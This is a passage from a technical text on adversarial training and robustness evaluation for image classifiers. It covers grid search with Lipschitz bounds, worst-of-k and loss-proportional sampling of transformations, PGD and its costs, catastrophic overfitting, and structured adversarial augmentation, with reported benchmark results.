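The exact count depends on the image, because no value can fall below 0 or rise above 255. A black pixel, for example, can only become brighter. But every value has at least nine options, so even the smallest possible count, 9³⁰⁷², exceeds 10²⁹³¹. Enumeration is infeasible even with a much smaller ε. If each value may change by only one level, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² (more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵) perturbations.

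A set this large can't be enumerated, but an exact search may still be possible. For a linear model, a program can construct the worst perturbation from the signs of the weights. Teo and colleagues' sorting procedure for spam is another shortcut. The computation a shortcut needs depends on how the loss varies across the set, rather than only on the number of members, as with enumeration.

### What a grid proves about the points in between

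The highest loss found by searching a grid within a continuous set is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but the grid alone gives no upper bound. For example, a classifier that withstands rotations of 10 and 12 degrees may still fail at 11. Engstrom and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 24 pixels on ImageNet, and neighbouring shifts in their grid were 12 pixels apart.

An upper limit requires knowledge of how fast the loss can change. Let ℓ(a) be the loss on one example under transformation a. The loss is *Lipschitz continuous* if there is a constant K such that

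$$|\ell(a) - \ell(b)| \le K\,\|a-b\| \quad \text{for all } a, b \in A$$

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the settings of the two transformations, such as the difference between two angles. If every member of A lies within a distance r of some grid point, then

$$\max_{a\in \text{grid}} \ell(a) \;\le\; \max_{a\in A} \ell(a) \;\le\; \max_{a\in \text{grid}} \ell(a) + Kr$$

Suppose a grid has a point every 2 degrees from −30 to 30, and the loss changes by at most 0.05 per degree. Every angle in this range is within 1 degree of a grid point, so if the highest loss on the grid is 0.9, the true maximum is at most 0.95. Reducing this uncertainty from 0.05 to 0.01 requires every angle to be within 0.2 degrees of a grid point, which takes 150 grid points.

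A program can save evaluations by refining the grid only where the maximum could be. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, describe such a search. Between two neighbouring points a and b, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\ell(a)+\ell(b)}{2} + \frac{K}{2}\,\|a-b\|$$

In the rotation example, if two neighbouring angles have losses of 0.30 and 0.32, the loss between them is at most 0.36. Since the program has already found a loss of 0.9 elsewhere, it can ignore this interval. It splits an interval only if its upper bound exceeds the highest loss found so far by more than a chosen tolerance.

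Durand and colleagues apply this method to changes in camera position, and Batten, Zheng and colleagues apply it to rotation, scaling, shearing and translation in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024). Both groups use it to bound the transformed image's pixel values, for which they can derive a constant from the geometry. Bounding the network's loss takes a further step.

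Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, use a different method to cover a whole range of rotations from sampled angles. Their classifier gives the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, which guarantees that the answer stays the same within a certain distance of that image. They test CIFAR-10 images at 556 angles, then use a Lipschitz bound to show that every rotation in between produces an image close enough to one of those tested. To tighten this bound, they compute 200 rotated images per interval without running the classifier on them, and the whole calculation takes less than 2 seconds per image. Running the classifier at the 556 angles takes far more computation. With the usual 10,000 noisy copies per angle, one image would need 5.56 million forward passes, although the group also developed a way to stop early.

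All these guarantees need a valid constant that limits how fast the loss can change. No such constant exists for the rotations of Pei and colleagues, because rounding makes the image jump at certain angles, and the loss can jump with it. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) builds on DIRECT, a 1993 search method that does not require the constant. But without some such limit, no finite number of evaluations can show how far the true maximum lies above the highest loss found.

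Even with a known constant, the required grid grows quickly with the number of settings. Suppose a transformation has d settings, each with a range of width w, and the distance between two transformations is the largest difference in any setting. To find the maximum to within η, a grid needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{Kw}{2\eta} \right\rceil^{d}$$

points, where the brackets mean rounding up. If each setting needs 150 values, as in the rotation example, one setting takes 150 points and three settings take 3,375,000. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the total is about 10⁶⁶⁸⁵. With only two values per number, it would still exceed 10⁹²⁴. A single point would be enough if the loss barely changed across the ball, but an ordinarily trained network, whose accuracy falls to 0% within the ball, is nowhere near that smooth.

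Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, shows that under a Lipschitz bound, no method needs fewer points than grid search in the worst case. If a program tries fewer points than the grid has cells and finds a loss of zero at each, at least one cell remains unexplored, and the loss could have a peak there. Gradients do not help, because they can also be zero at every point tried. Benning points out that such a function is chosen to defeat the search, and that a randomly selected function is unlikely to behave this way. The huge grid is therefore needed for a guarantee that covers every loss function with the given Lipschitz constant, but a search on a real network may find a high loss much sooner.

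## Is it enough to try a few sampled transformations?

When a set is too large to enumerate, a program can try a few members chosen at random. In training, the *worst-of-k* method does the following for each example:

1. Draw k transformations at random from A and apply each one to the example.
2. Run a forward pass on each of the k altered copies.
3. Keep the copy with the highest loss and discard the others.
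4. Run a backward pass on that copy and update the parameters.

With k = 1, this is ordinary random augmentation. As k grows, the highest loss found approaches the worst-case loss. In the earlier example with four transformations and losses of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 for one random draw, 0.64 for the worse of two draws, and 0.88 for the worst of ten. The search uses only the model's outputs, so it also works for transformations that have no gradient, such as replacing a word.

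### The chance of finding a failure

Suppose the model misclassifies an example under a share p of the transformations in A. Each random draw misses these failures with probability 1 − p, so the chance that k independent draws include at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Share of the set that fools the model | Chance that ten draws find a failure | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
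| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 |
| 1 in 775 | 1.3% | 2,321 |

The size of the set does not appear in the formula, so a few draws can be enough to find a failure even in an infinite set, provided that failures are common. When failures are rare, random sampling can take more draws than checking every point once. If only one point in a grid of 775 fools the model, a 95% chance of finding it takes 2,321 draws, because random draws often repeat points.

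Training samples transformations of each image many times, so it has many chances to find a rare failure. Suppose 1% of the transformations of an image fool the model, and training passes over the data 200 times. If the share stayed at 1%, random augmentation would train on a failure for that image about twice, and worst-of-10 about 19 times.

By the same formula, if a model classifies an image correctly under 299 random transformations, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the transformations fool it. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes training models for this kind of guarantee, with robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them. It reports a better balance between average and worst-case performance than adversarial training gives, with considerably less computation. Such a guarantee is useful against random disturbances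 but weak against an attacker, who can search for the few transformations that fool the model.

### Rotating and shifting images

Engstrom and colleagues tested worst-of-k on the set described earlier, which combines rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. This set is small enough to check with a fine grid. Black pixels filled the areas that a rotation or shift left empty.

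They searched this set in three ways. The grid search tried all 775 combinations of angle and shift. Worst-of-10 tried ten random combinations. The gradient search started from one random combination and took 200 PGD steps, each changing the angle and the two shifts in the direction that raised the loss. The gradients exist because the program blends the values of neighbouring pixels instead of rounding positions.

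They compared standard training with random augmentation, which applies one random rotation and shift to every training image, and with worst-of-10. Standard training for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already includes random crops. Worst-of-10 requires roughly six times as much computation for training.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one random transformation | Accuracy under grid search |
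|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| | Random augmentation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| | Random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| | Random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

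On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random augmentation produced most of the improvement, and worst-of-10 added another 1.5 and 10 points, respectively. On ImageNet, random augmentation barely changed accuracy under grid search and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Worst-of-10 raised accuracy under grid search by 21 points over standard training without lowering clean accuracy.

The ten-point drop obscures part of the benefit of random augmentation on ImageNet. The grid includes the unaltered image, so any image that a network classifies correctly across the whole grid also counts towards its clean accuracy. Of the unaltered photographs that each network classified correctly, 41% withstood the grid after standard training and 50% after random augmentation. Worst-of-10 still did much better, at 69%.

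Testing rotations and shifts separately would have overstated the network's robustness. The standard CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 66.2% of images under every shift in the grid and 24.7% under every rotation, but only 2.8% under every combination of the two. Training against pixel perturbations in a norm ball raised accuracy under grid search only to 6.0% on CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST.

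Engstrom and colleagues also trained on a wider set, with rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13%, but still tested on the original set. With worst-of-10 training, the wider set raised accuracy under grid search from 69.2% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 52.8% to 50.2% on ImageNet.

Random transformations can also help when the network is in use. In another experiment, the network classified several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each test image, and the program output the most common label. Together with worst-of-10 training, this vote brought accuracy under grid search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Without robust training, voting can lower accuracy. For the standard MNIST network, accuracy under grid search fell from 26.0% to 18.8%.

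### Why ten random tries beat 200 gradient steps

Engstrom and colleagues ran all three searches on the standard networks. A stronger search leaves a lower accuracy.

| Search | Passes per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random transformation | 1 | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| 200 gradient steps | about 400 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
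| Grid | 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The gradient search did worse than ten random tries on all three datasets, although it used about 40 times as many passes. On CIFAR-10, it did less damage than a single random transformation, and on ImageNet it did barely more.

To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted which angles fooled the networks for 50 random images from each dataset. An image could fail in several separate ranges of angles, with correct answers in between. Plots of the loss against angle and shift showed many low peaks. A gradient search climbs the peak nearest its starting point and stops, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction. Random draws can land anywhere, so neither problem affects them.

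Restarting the gradient search from ten random points would combine the two methods, but it would take about 4,000 passes per image, five times as many as the whole grid. With only three settings to search, the grid takes less computation and is more thorough. Gradient search works better for pixel perturbations in a norm ball, where it consistently finds high losses.

Ten random draws also missed many failures. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, grid search lowered accuracy by 90 points and worst-of-10 by 72, about four fifths as much. On the network trained with random augmentation, grid search lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 58.9%, but worst-of-10 only to 79.9%, about a third as much. Augmentation had removed most of the common failures, and by the formula above, ten draws seldom find the rare ones that remain.

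Testing with worst-of-10 alone would therefore have overstated this network's accuracy under the grid by 21 points. Training with worst-of-10 has the same weakness, since its search finds fewer failures as the network improves. Engstrom and colleagues expect that a more reliable search would improve the results further, but note that extra draws quickly increase the computation required.

### Keeping the worst copy to improve clean accuracy

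*MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses the same procedure for a different purpose, to make networks more accurate on unaltered data. It generates several random copies of each example with an existing augmentation method and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

They explain the benefit with a calculation for Gaussian noise. Suppose each copy adds independent noise z with standard deviation σ to every pixel. If σ is small, the loss changes by approximately ∇ₓL · z, which is a normally distributed number with mean zero. Averaged over many copies, these changes cancel out. The largest of k changes does not cancel, and the expected loss on the worst copy is approximately

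$$L(\theta, x, y) + c_k\,\sigma\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2$$

where c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. Training on the worst copy therefore penalises a large gradient, which makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input. Training on the average has no such term to first order in σ.

c_k grows slowly, in proportion to √(log k) for large k. It is 1.03 for four draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. This slow growth is why random sampling cannot replace a gradient search in a norm ball. Noise on the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 55σ. In the same linear approximation, a perturbation of that length along the gradient would raise the loss 36 times as much as the best of ten random draws. Random sampling would need more than 10⁶⁶⁷ draws to match it.

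A mild search may be enough for clean accuracy. Gong and colleagues combined their method with Cutout, which blanks out a random square of the image. With a ResNet-110 network, accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 75.3% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These figures are averages over five training runs, and the gains are several times the reported variation between runs.

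More draws did not always help. Gong and colleagues varied k on CIFAR-100:

| Copies per image | ResNet-110 | WideResNet-28-10 (a larger network) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| 20 | 74.4% | 82.4% |

The smaller network did best with four or ten copies and lost about half of the gain with twenty. Gong and colleagues suggest using more copies for larger networks.

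On ImageNet, they used four copies made with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. CutMix is not strictly a transformation, because it changes the label, but keeping the worst copy works the same way. Accuracy rose slightly, from 79.8% to 80.3% for ResNet-101 and from 85.6% to 85.8% for Fix-EfficientNet-B8, which was then the best result without extra training data.

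The method also helped language models of the time. The program made two versions of each sentence, each with a random selection of words blanked out, and trained on the one the model did worse on. On Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, from 55.0 to 54.3.

In one experiment, sampling even did better than a gradient search. Gong and colleagues trained classifiers of the kind described earlier, which give the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. They measured the share of CIFAR-10 images for which the answer is correct and provably stays the same under any perturbation of length up to 1.0. This share was 23% after training on random noise, 38% after adversarial training with PGD and 40% after training on the worst noisy copy. They tried between 5 and 150 copies per image. Gong and colleagues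 think that training on random noise suits such a classifier better because it has to cope with random noise on every input.

They describe the computation their method adds as insignificant, because it needs only extra forward passes. But if a forward and a backward pass take the same amount of computation, four copies multiply the training computation by 2.5 and ten copies by 5.5. This is still less than training on all the copies, which would also need a backward pass for each.

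The measure used to choose among copies also matters. *ActiveAugment* (2026) compares eight measures of how informative an altered copy is, using each to choose among six augmentations for every image. Five of the measures strongly favoured flips, followed by Gaussian noise and rotations, and rarely selected blurring. The other three favoured blurring, and networks trained with them were consistently less accurate. Blurring changed the internal representation of an image relatively little in the networks tested.

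### Sampling in proportion to the loss

Worst-of-k always keeps the highest loss it finds. Hounie and colleagues use a milder rule, which picks each transformation with a probability proportional to its loss. For a finite set, the probability of transformation a is

$$\lambda(a) = \frac{L(\theta, a(x), y)}{\sum_{b\in A} L(\theta, b(x), y)}$$

In the four-transformation example, the losses add up to 2. The unchanged image therefore has a probability of 0.10, the clockwise rotation 0.45, the anticlockwise rotation 0.20 and the shift 0.25. The expected loss is

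$$0.10\times0.2 + 0.45\times0.9 + 0.20\times0.4 + 0.25\times0.5 = 0.63$$

This is well below the maximum of 0.9 and almost the same as the 0.64 from keeping the worse of two random draws. In general, the rule raises the expected loss above the plain average by the variance of the losses divided by their average, which here is 0.065/0.5 = 0.13.

The rule is a special case of the density that Robey and colleagues derived, with the threshold μ set to zero. It comes from maximising the expected loss while penalising distributions that concentrate on a few transformations. For a finite set, the quantity to maximise is

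$$\sum_{a\in A}\lambda(a)\,L(\theta,a(x),y) \;-\; c\sum_{a\in A}\lambda(a)^2$$

where c sets the strength of the penalty. Hounie and colleagues print the second term with a plus sign, which must be a mistake. Robey and colleagues, whose solution they use, put an upper limit on the squared term, and such a limit enters the maximisation with a minus sign.

The example confirms this. The sum of squares is 0.25 for equal probabilities, 0.315 for loss-proportional ones and 1 when all the probability is on the clockwise rotation. With c = 1 and a minus sign, these distributions score 0.25, 0.315 and −0.1, and the loss-proportional one scores highest of all possible distributions. With a plus sign, they score 0.75, 0.945 and 1.9, so maximising the formula would put all the probability on the clockwise rotation, with no smoothing. The error does not affect the experiments because the sampling algorithm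 never uses this term.

For a large set, a program cannot compute the sum of all the losses. Hounie and colleagues avoid it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling method that needs only the ratio of two losses:

1. Draw a transformation at random and compute its loss.
2. Draw another at random as a proposal and compute its loss.
3. If the proposal has the higher loss, switch to it. Otherwise, switch with a probability equal to the new loss divided by the old one.
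4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then train on the current transformation.

For example, the program would switch from the clockwise rotation to the anticlockwise one with a probability of 0.4/0.9, or 44%. Each proposal takes one forward pass and no gradients. If the program continued for long enough, it would select transformations with exactly the intended probabilities.

Hounie and colleagues stop after two proposals, so choosing a transformation takes three forward passes. In the four-transformation example, the expected loss is then 0.61, already close to 0.63. Keeping the worst of the same three draws would give 0.72.

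Two proposals are not enough when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of the transformations have a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss of 0.01. Sampling from the intended distribution would give a bad transformation 83% of the time, but three random draws include one only 3% of the time. This method also relies on random draws to find failures, so the worst-of-k formula limits it too.

### A limit that sets the amount of augmentation

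Hounie and colleagues also let the program decide how much weight to give the altered examples. Training minimises the average loss on the unaltered examples, subject to the condition that the average loss on the selected altered examples stays below a chosen limit τ. The program gives the altered loss a weight γ, which starts at zero, and updates it after every batch:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \gamma + \eta\,(\text{altered loss} - \tau)\big)$$

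Here η is a small step size. While the altered loss is above the limit, γ rises and training concentrates more on the altered examples. Once the loss falls below the limit, γ shrinks. In most runs, γ rose until the network met the limit, then declined towards the end of training. If the limit is loose enough, γ returns to zero and augmentation stops. Someone still has to choose the limit. Hounie and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out parts of the training data.

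Their experiments measured clean accuracy and compared it with that of TrivialAugment, which picks an operation and its strength uniformly at random. The program applied one transformation at a time from a set of common image operations, such as rotations, shears and colour changes. In the wider of two versions of the set, rotations went up to 135 degrees.

| Data and network, wider set | TrivialAugment | Hounie and colleagues |
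|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40-2 | 96.32% | 97.05% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 97.46% | 97.85% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40-2 | 79.86% | 81.19% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 84.33% | 84.89% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 98.11% | 98.01% |

The improvements on CIFAR are larger than the 95% confidence intervals of the new results, which are at most 0.24 points. However, the TrivialAugment figures come from its own publication, so differences between training runs may explain part of the gap. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy fell slightly. Rotations of up to 135 degrees may change the correct label of a digit, and a method that favours high losses would pick such rotations more often.

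A second experiment is better evidence for sampling by loss. When Hounie and colleagues kept the limit on the altered loss but drew the transformations uniformly, the test error was higher than with loss-proportional sampling at the same limits. With loss-proportional sampling, the program also drew geometric operations more often than changes of colour, particularly on SVHN, and extreme strengths more often than moderate ones.

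*SERUM* (2026), a method for marking AI-generated images, favours difficult transformations in a simpler way. It gives each type of augmentation a priority between 0 and 1, adjusts the priorities during training and draws high-priority types more often. It adds 0.001 to every priority so that no type disappears. The priorities are the same for all images, whereas Hounie and colleagues make a separate choice for each image.

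### Adding noise to a gradient search

Random proposals cannot work for pixel perturbations in a norm ball, where almost no random draw comes near the worst case. Robey and colleagues aim at the same loss-proportional distribution there, but use a method called Langevin Monte Carlo, which combines gradient steps with random noise:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big[\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\big)\Big]$$

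Π returns the perturbation to the norm ball, ξ is random noise, and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. Taking the logarithm of the loss does not change the sign of its gradient, so at T = 0 the method is ordinary PGD. With noise, the method can end at different perturbations instead of always climbing to the nearest peak. To sample the distribution exactly, it would also have to accept or reject each step, as in Metropolis-Hastings, but Robey and colleagues leave this out.

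Their training problem swaps the objective and the constraint in the method of Hounie and colleagues. It minimises the loss on perturbed examples while limiting the loss on clean examples to at most ρ. The weight on the clean loss rises whenever that loss exceeds ρ. A higher ρ allows more errors on clean examples and usually makes the model more robust.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network and ε = 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD search. TRADES, one of the methods compared, penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

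| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% | 28 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% | 288 |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% | 422 |
| Langevin, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% | 421 |
| Langevin, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 421 |

With ρ = 0.5, the Langevin method improved on PGD in both accuracies, and with ρ = 1.1 it improved on TRADES in both. Training with it took as long as with TRADES and 15 times as long as ordinary training. It needed fewer search steps than PGD to reach a given robustness. With three steps per update and ρ = 1.0, it reached 50.2% robust accuracy, compared with 48.1% for PGD with ten steps.

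The random sampling may not have caused these gains. The method also differs from PGD training in that it limits the clean loss, and its search maximises the difference between the outputs on clean and perturbed images instead of the cross-entropy loss. The noise was also very weak. Robey and colleagues tried values of √(2ηT) from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ and found that robustness began to fall above 10⁻⁴, the value they used for CIFAR-10.

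They credit the automatic adjustment of the weight on the clean loss, because no run with a fixed weight exceeded 49.5% robust accuracy. But the run that reached 49.5% had a clean accuracy of 86.4%, so it did better on both measures than the automatically adjusted run with ρ = 0.5.

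## When can gradients find a bad transformation without listing the set?

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst perturbation in an infinity-norm ball. Neural networks have no such formula, so adversarial training searches the ball in small steps, treating the network at each step as linear near the current point.

### A linear classifier needs no search

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, computes w·x + b from the input x and outputs the sign of the result. If the correct label is y, the margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is correct. The logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−m)).

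Suppose each coordinate of x may change by at most ε. A change of δᵢ in coordinate i changes the margin by ywᵢδᵢ, whatever happens to the other coordinates. The worst perturbation therefore moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin:

$$\delta_i = -\epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i), \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) = m - \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

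For example, suppose the three weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, whose absolute values add up to 1.0. An example with label +1 has a margin of 0.4, and ε is 0.1. The worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.1. The margin falls to 0.3 and the loss rises from 0.513 to 0.554. The prediction stays correct for every ε below 0.4.

This ball has infinitely many members, but the signs of three weights are enough to find the worst one, because each coordinate affects the margin separately.

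Adversarial training of a linear classifier therefore needs no inner search. The program minimises the average of

$$\log\Big(1 + e^{-m_i + \epsilon\sum_j |w_j|}\Big)$$

over the training examples, at about the cost of ordinary training. With more than two classes, the same formula gives the largest lead that each wrong class can gain over the correct one, using the difference between the two classes' weights in place of w. Ten classes need nine such calculations.

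### Projected gradient descent

Within a small enough region, a neural network's loss is also nearly linear in the input:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The largest value of the right side is L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The gradient-sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the perturbation that attains this value. In the three-weight example, this approximation gives a loss of 0.553, compared with the true 0.554. But in a deep network, the gradient can change direction within the ball, so a single large step may go past the places where the loss is high.

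PGD takes smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ in the ball.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on x + δ to find how the loss changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return to the allowed set by cutting any change larger than ε back to ε, and any pixel value outside the brightness range back to its limit.
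5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete, then train on the resulting image.

In symbols, one step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big[\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big]$$

where Π stands for the return to the set. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ten steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. A pixel that starts with a change of +5/255 and keeps a positive gradient moves to 7/255, then to 9/255, which the program cuts back to 8/255. Ten steps can cover 20/255, so a pixel can cross the whole range from −8/255 to 8/255 wherever it starts.

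If each search step takes as much computation as a training step, training with K search steps takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 11 times as much for ten steps. Robey and colleagues report timings close to this, with ten-step PGD taking about ten times as long as ordinary training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count the computation in more detail in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because its backward pass computes gradients for the parameters as well as for the network's inner layers. A search step takes only two, because it needs no parameter gradients. Ten search steps and one training step therefore take as much computation as 23 forward passes, 7.7 times as much as an ordinary training step. TRADES, which also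 compares the outputs on clean and perturbed images, brings the total to 27 forward passes, or 9 times as much.

### Why PGD gives only a lower bound

Every perturbation that PGD returns is in the ball, so its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. But PGD cannot rule out another perturbation in the ball with a higher loss.

The main evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case is that it reached very similar losses when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from many points in the ball of allowed perturbations. If the ball contained many much higher local maxima, some of those runs should have found one. But on rotations and shifts, gradient search often stopped at a low local maximum.

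Even with restarts, a gradient search can still miss a rare peak in the loss, just as random draws can miss a rare failure. Measured accuracy also depends on which search is used. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy tends to be about one percentage point higher under their 40-step PGD search than under AutoAttack.

Operations inside a network can also hide its gradients. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds one to a network that has already been adversarially trained. Before each activation function, the operation replaces any internal value close to its average with that average. If the average is 2 and values from 1.8 to 2.2 count as close, an input of 2.1 becomes 2, while 2.3 stays the same.

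The operation blocks small disturbances because its output is constant inside the band. The gradient through it is therefore zero there, so PGD gets no information about slightly larger changes that would leave the band and affect the answer.

Amini and colleagues acknowledged this and checked it in two ways on a small network, ResNet-18. Adding the operation raised accuracy under Square Attack, a search that uses no gradients, from 57.4% to 60.3%. They also adapted PGD to avoid changing values inside the bands. This reduced accuracy slightly, from 53.9% under ordinary PGD to 53.6%, which was still above the original network's 51.6%.

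The gain from this operation disappeared under an adapted search on the largest CIFAR-10 network, the earlier example of a RobustBench score that fell under such a search. With the operation, the network scored 73.10% under that search, below the 73.71% it scored without the operation. The 62.12% record for ImageNet may also be too high, because it comes from adding the same operation to a network that scored 59.56% without it.

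### Cheaper searches and catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the search, so researchers tried to shorten it. "Free" adversarial training, introduced in 2019, reuses gradients that training already computes. A backward pass that continues to the input gives the gradients for both the parameters and the pixels. The program uses the parameter gradients to update the network and the pixel gradients to update the perturbation, and repeats this several times on the same batch. If it repeats each batch eight times but makes one eighth as many passes through the data, the total computation stays close to that of ordinary training. However, each perturbation is one network update out of date.

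Zhao and colleagues describe related methods that can reduce the work of the search by starting it from an earlier perturbation. The starting point can be the perturbation from the previous batch, the one found for the same image on the last pass through the data, or a running combination of past gradients.

In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter reduced the search to a single gradient-sign step from a random starting perturbation, so each update needs only two forward and two backward passes.

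Single-step training can fail suddenly, which is known as *catastrophic overfitting*. Within a single pass through the data, accuracy under PGD can drop to almost zero while accuracy under the single-step search stays high.

A simple curve shows how it can happen. Let t run from 0, the unaltered image, to 1, the end of a full gradient-sign step, and suppose the loss along the way is

$$\ell(t) = 0.2 + 2t - 2t^2$$

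The loss rises at first, so the gradient points towards t = 1. But a single full step misses the peak of 0.7 halfway along and lands at t = 1, where the loss is 0.2, the same as at the start. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches the peak in two steps. Training only on the image at t = 1 doesn't penalise the high loss at the peak. It can therefore keep the loss low on the images that the single-step search finds by bending the loss surface, without making the network robust.

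One remedy is to run PGD on a few training images from time to time and stop training when accuracy on them collapses. Later methods try to prevent the collapse. Some add stronger random noise before the step, and others penalise the network when the gradients at two points in the ball differ, which keeps the loss closer to linear. The penalty needs extra backward passes, which use up some of the time saved. Starting from earlier perturbations also helps. None of these methods has solved the problem, and in 2024 Zhao and colleagues still listed catastrophic overfitting among four main challenges for adversarial training.

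Robust overfitting is a different, slower problem that also affects training with a full PGD search. The network keeps becoming more robust on its training images while its robust accuracy on test images declines. Ordinary data augmentation can help. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained with PGD on images mixed by CutMix and tested a running average of the network's parameters instead of the latest ones. CutMix alone gave about the same peak robust accuracy as random crops, but with averaging it gave about three points more. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 60.07% robust accuracy without extra data, a record for that setting at the time.

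Training can also penalise sensitivity directly instead of searching for a bad transformation. In *TASER*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) use a separate model to estimate the direction in which the training data become denser around each input. The simpler of their two penalties penalises variation between examples in the network's response to small moves in that direction. They note that the method gives no formal bound on the model's error.

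### Gradients for natural-looking changes

*Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations* (Luo, Mobahi and Bengio) converts the pixel gradient into a smooth distortion or a colour change so that adversarial changes look natural. The goal was to make networks more accurate on ordinary images.

A distortion moves every pixel a small amount horizontally and vertically, so even a 32-by-32 image has 2,048 settings. That is far too many for a grid, and random sampling would rarely come near the worst combination, but a gradient-based search can adjust all the settings at once.

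The method assumes that a point in the picture keeps its brightness as it moves. If the picture gets brighter towards the right, shifting its content slightly to the left makes each pixel brighter. The program can therefore translate "a brighter pixel here would raise the loss" into "move the content to the left here". It also penalises large movements and differences between neighbouring pixels. The best horizontal movement then has a formula:

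$$u = -c\,(I + sP)^{-1}(g \odot z_x)$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss at each pixel, z_x is how fast brightness changes from left to right, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. P measures differences between neighbouring movements, s sets how strongly the method smooths the movements, I is the identity matrix, and c sets the overall size. The vertical movement has the same form.

As with the linear classifier, the formula replaces the search, but only for a linear approximation of the loss. The formula uses one image gradient and a matrix that is the same for all images of the same size. For recolouring, a second formula penalises colour changes that would alter the picture's edges. In one example, recolouring a picture of a toy cow lowered a network's confidence in "cow" from 87% to 61%.

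The gains in accuracy were small. Luo and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each result and compared the method with AutoAugment and RandAugment, two standard augmentation methods:

| Data | Best result without the method | Best result with it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 95.70% | 95.86% |
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 77.41% | 77.45% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 97.52% | 97.60% |
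| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | 85.68% | 85.87% |

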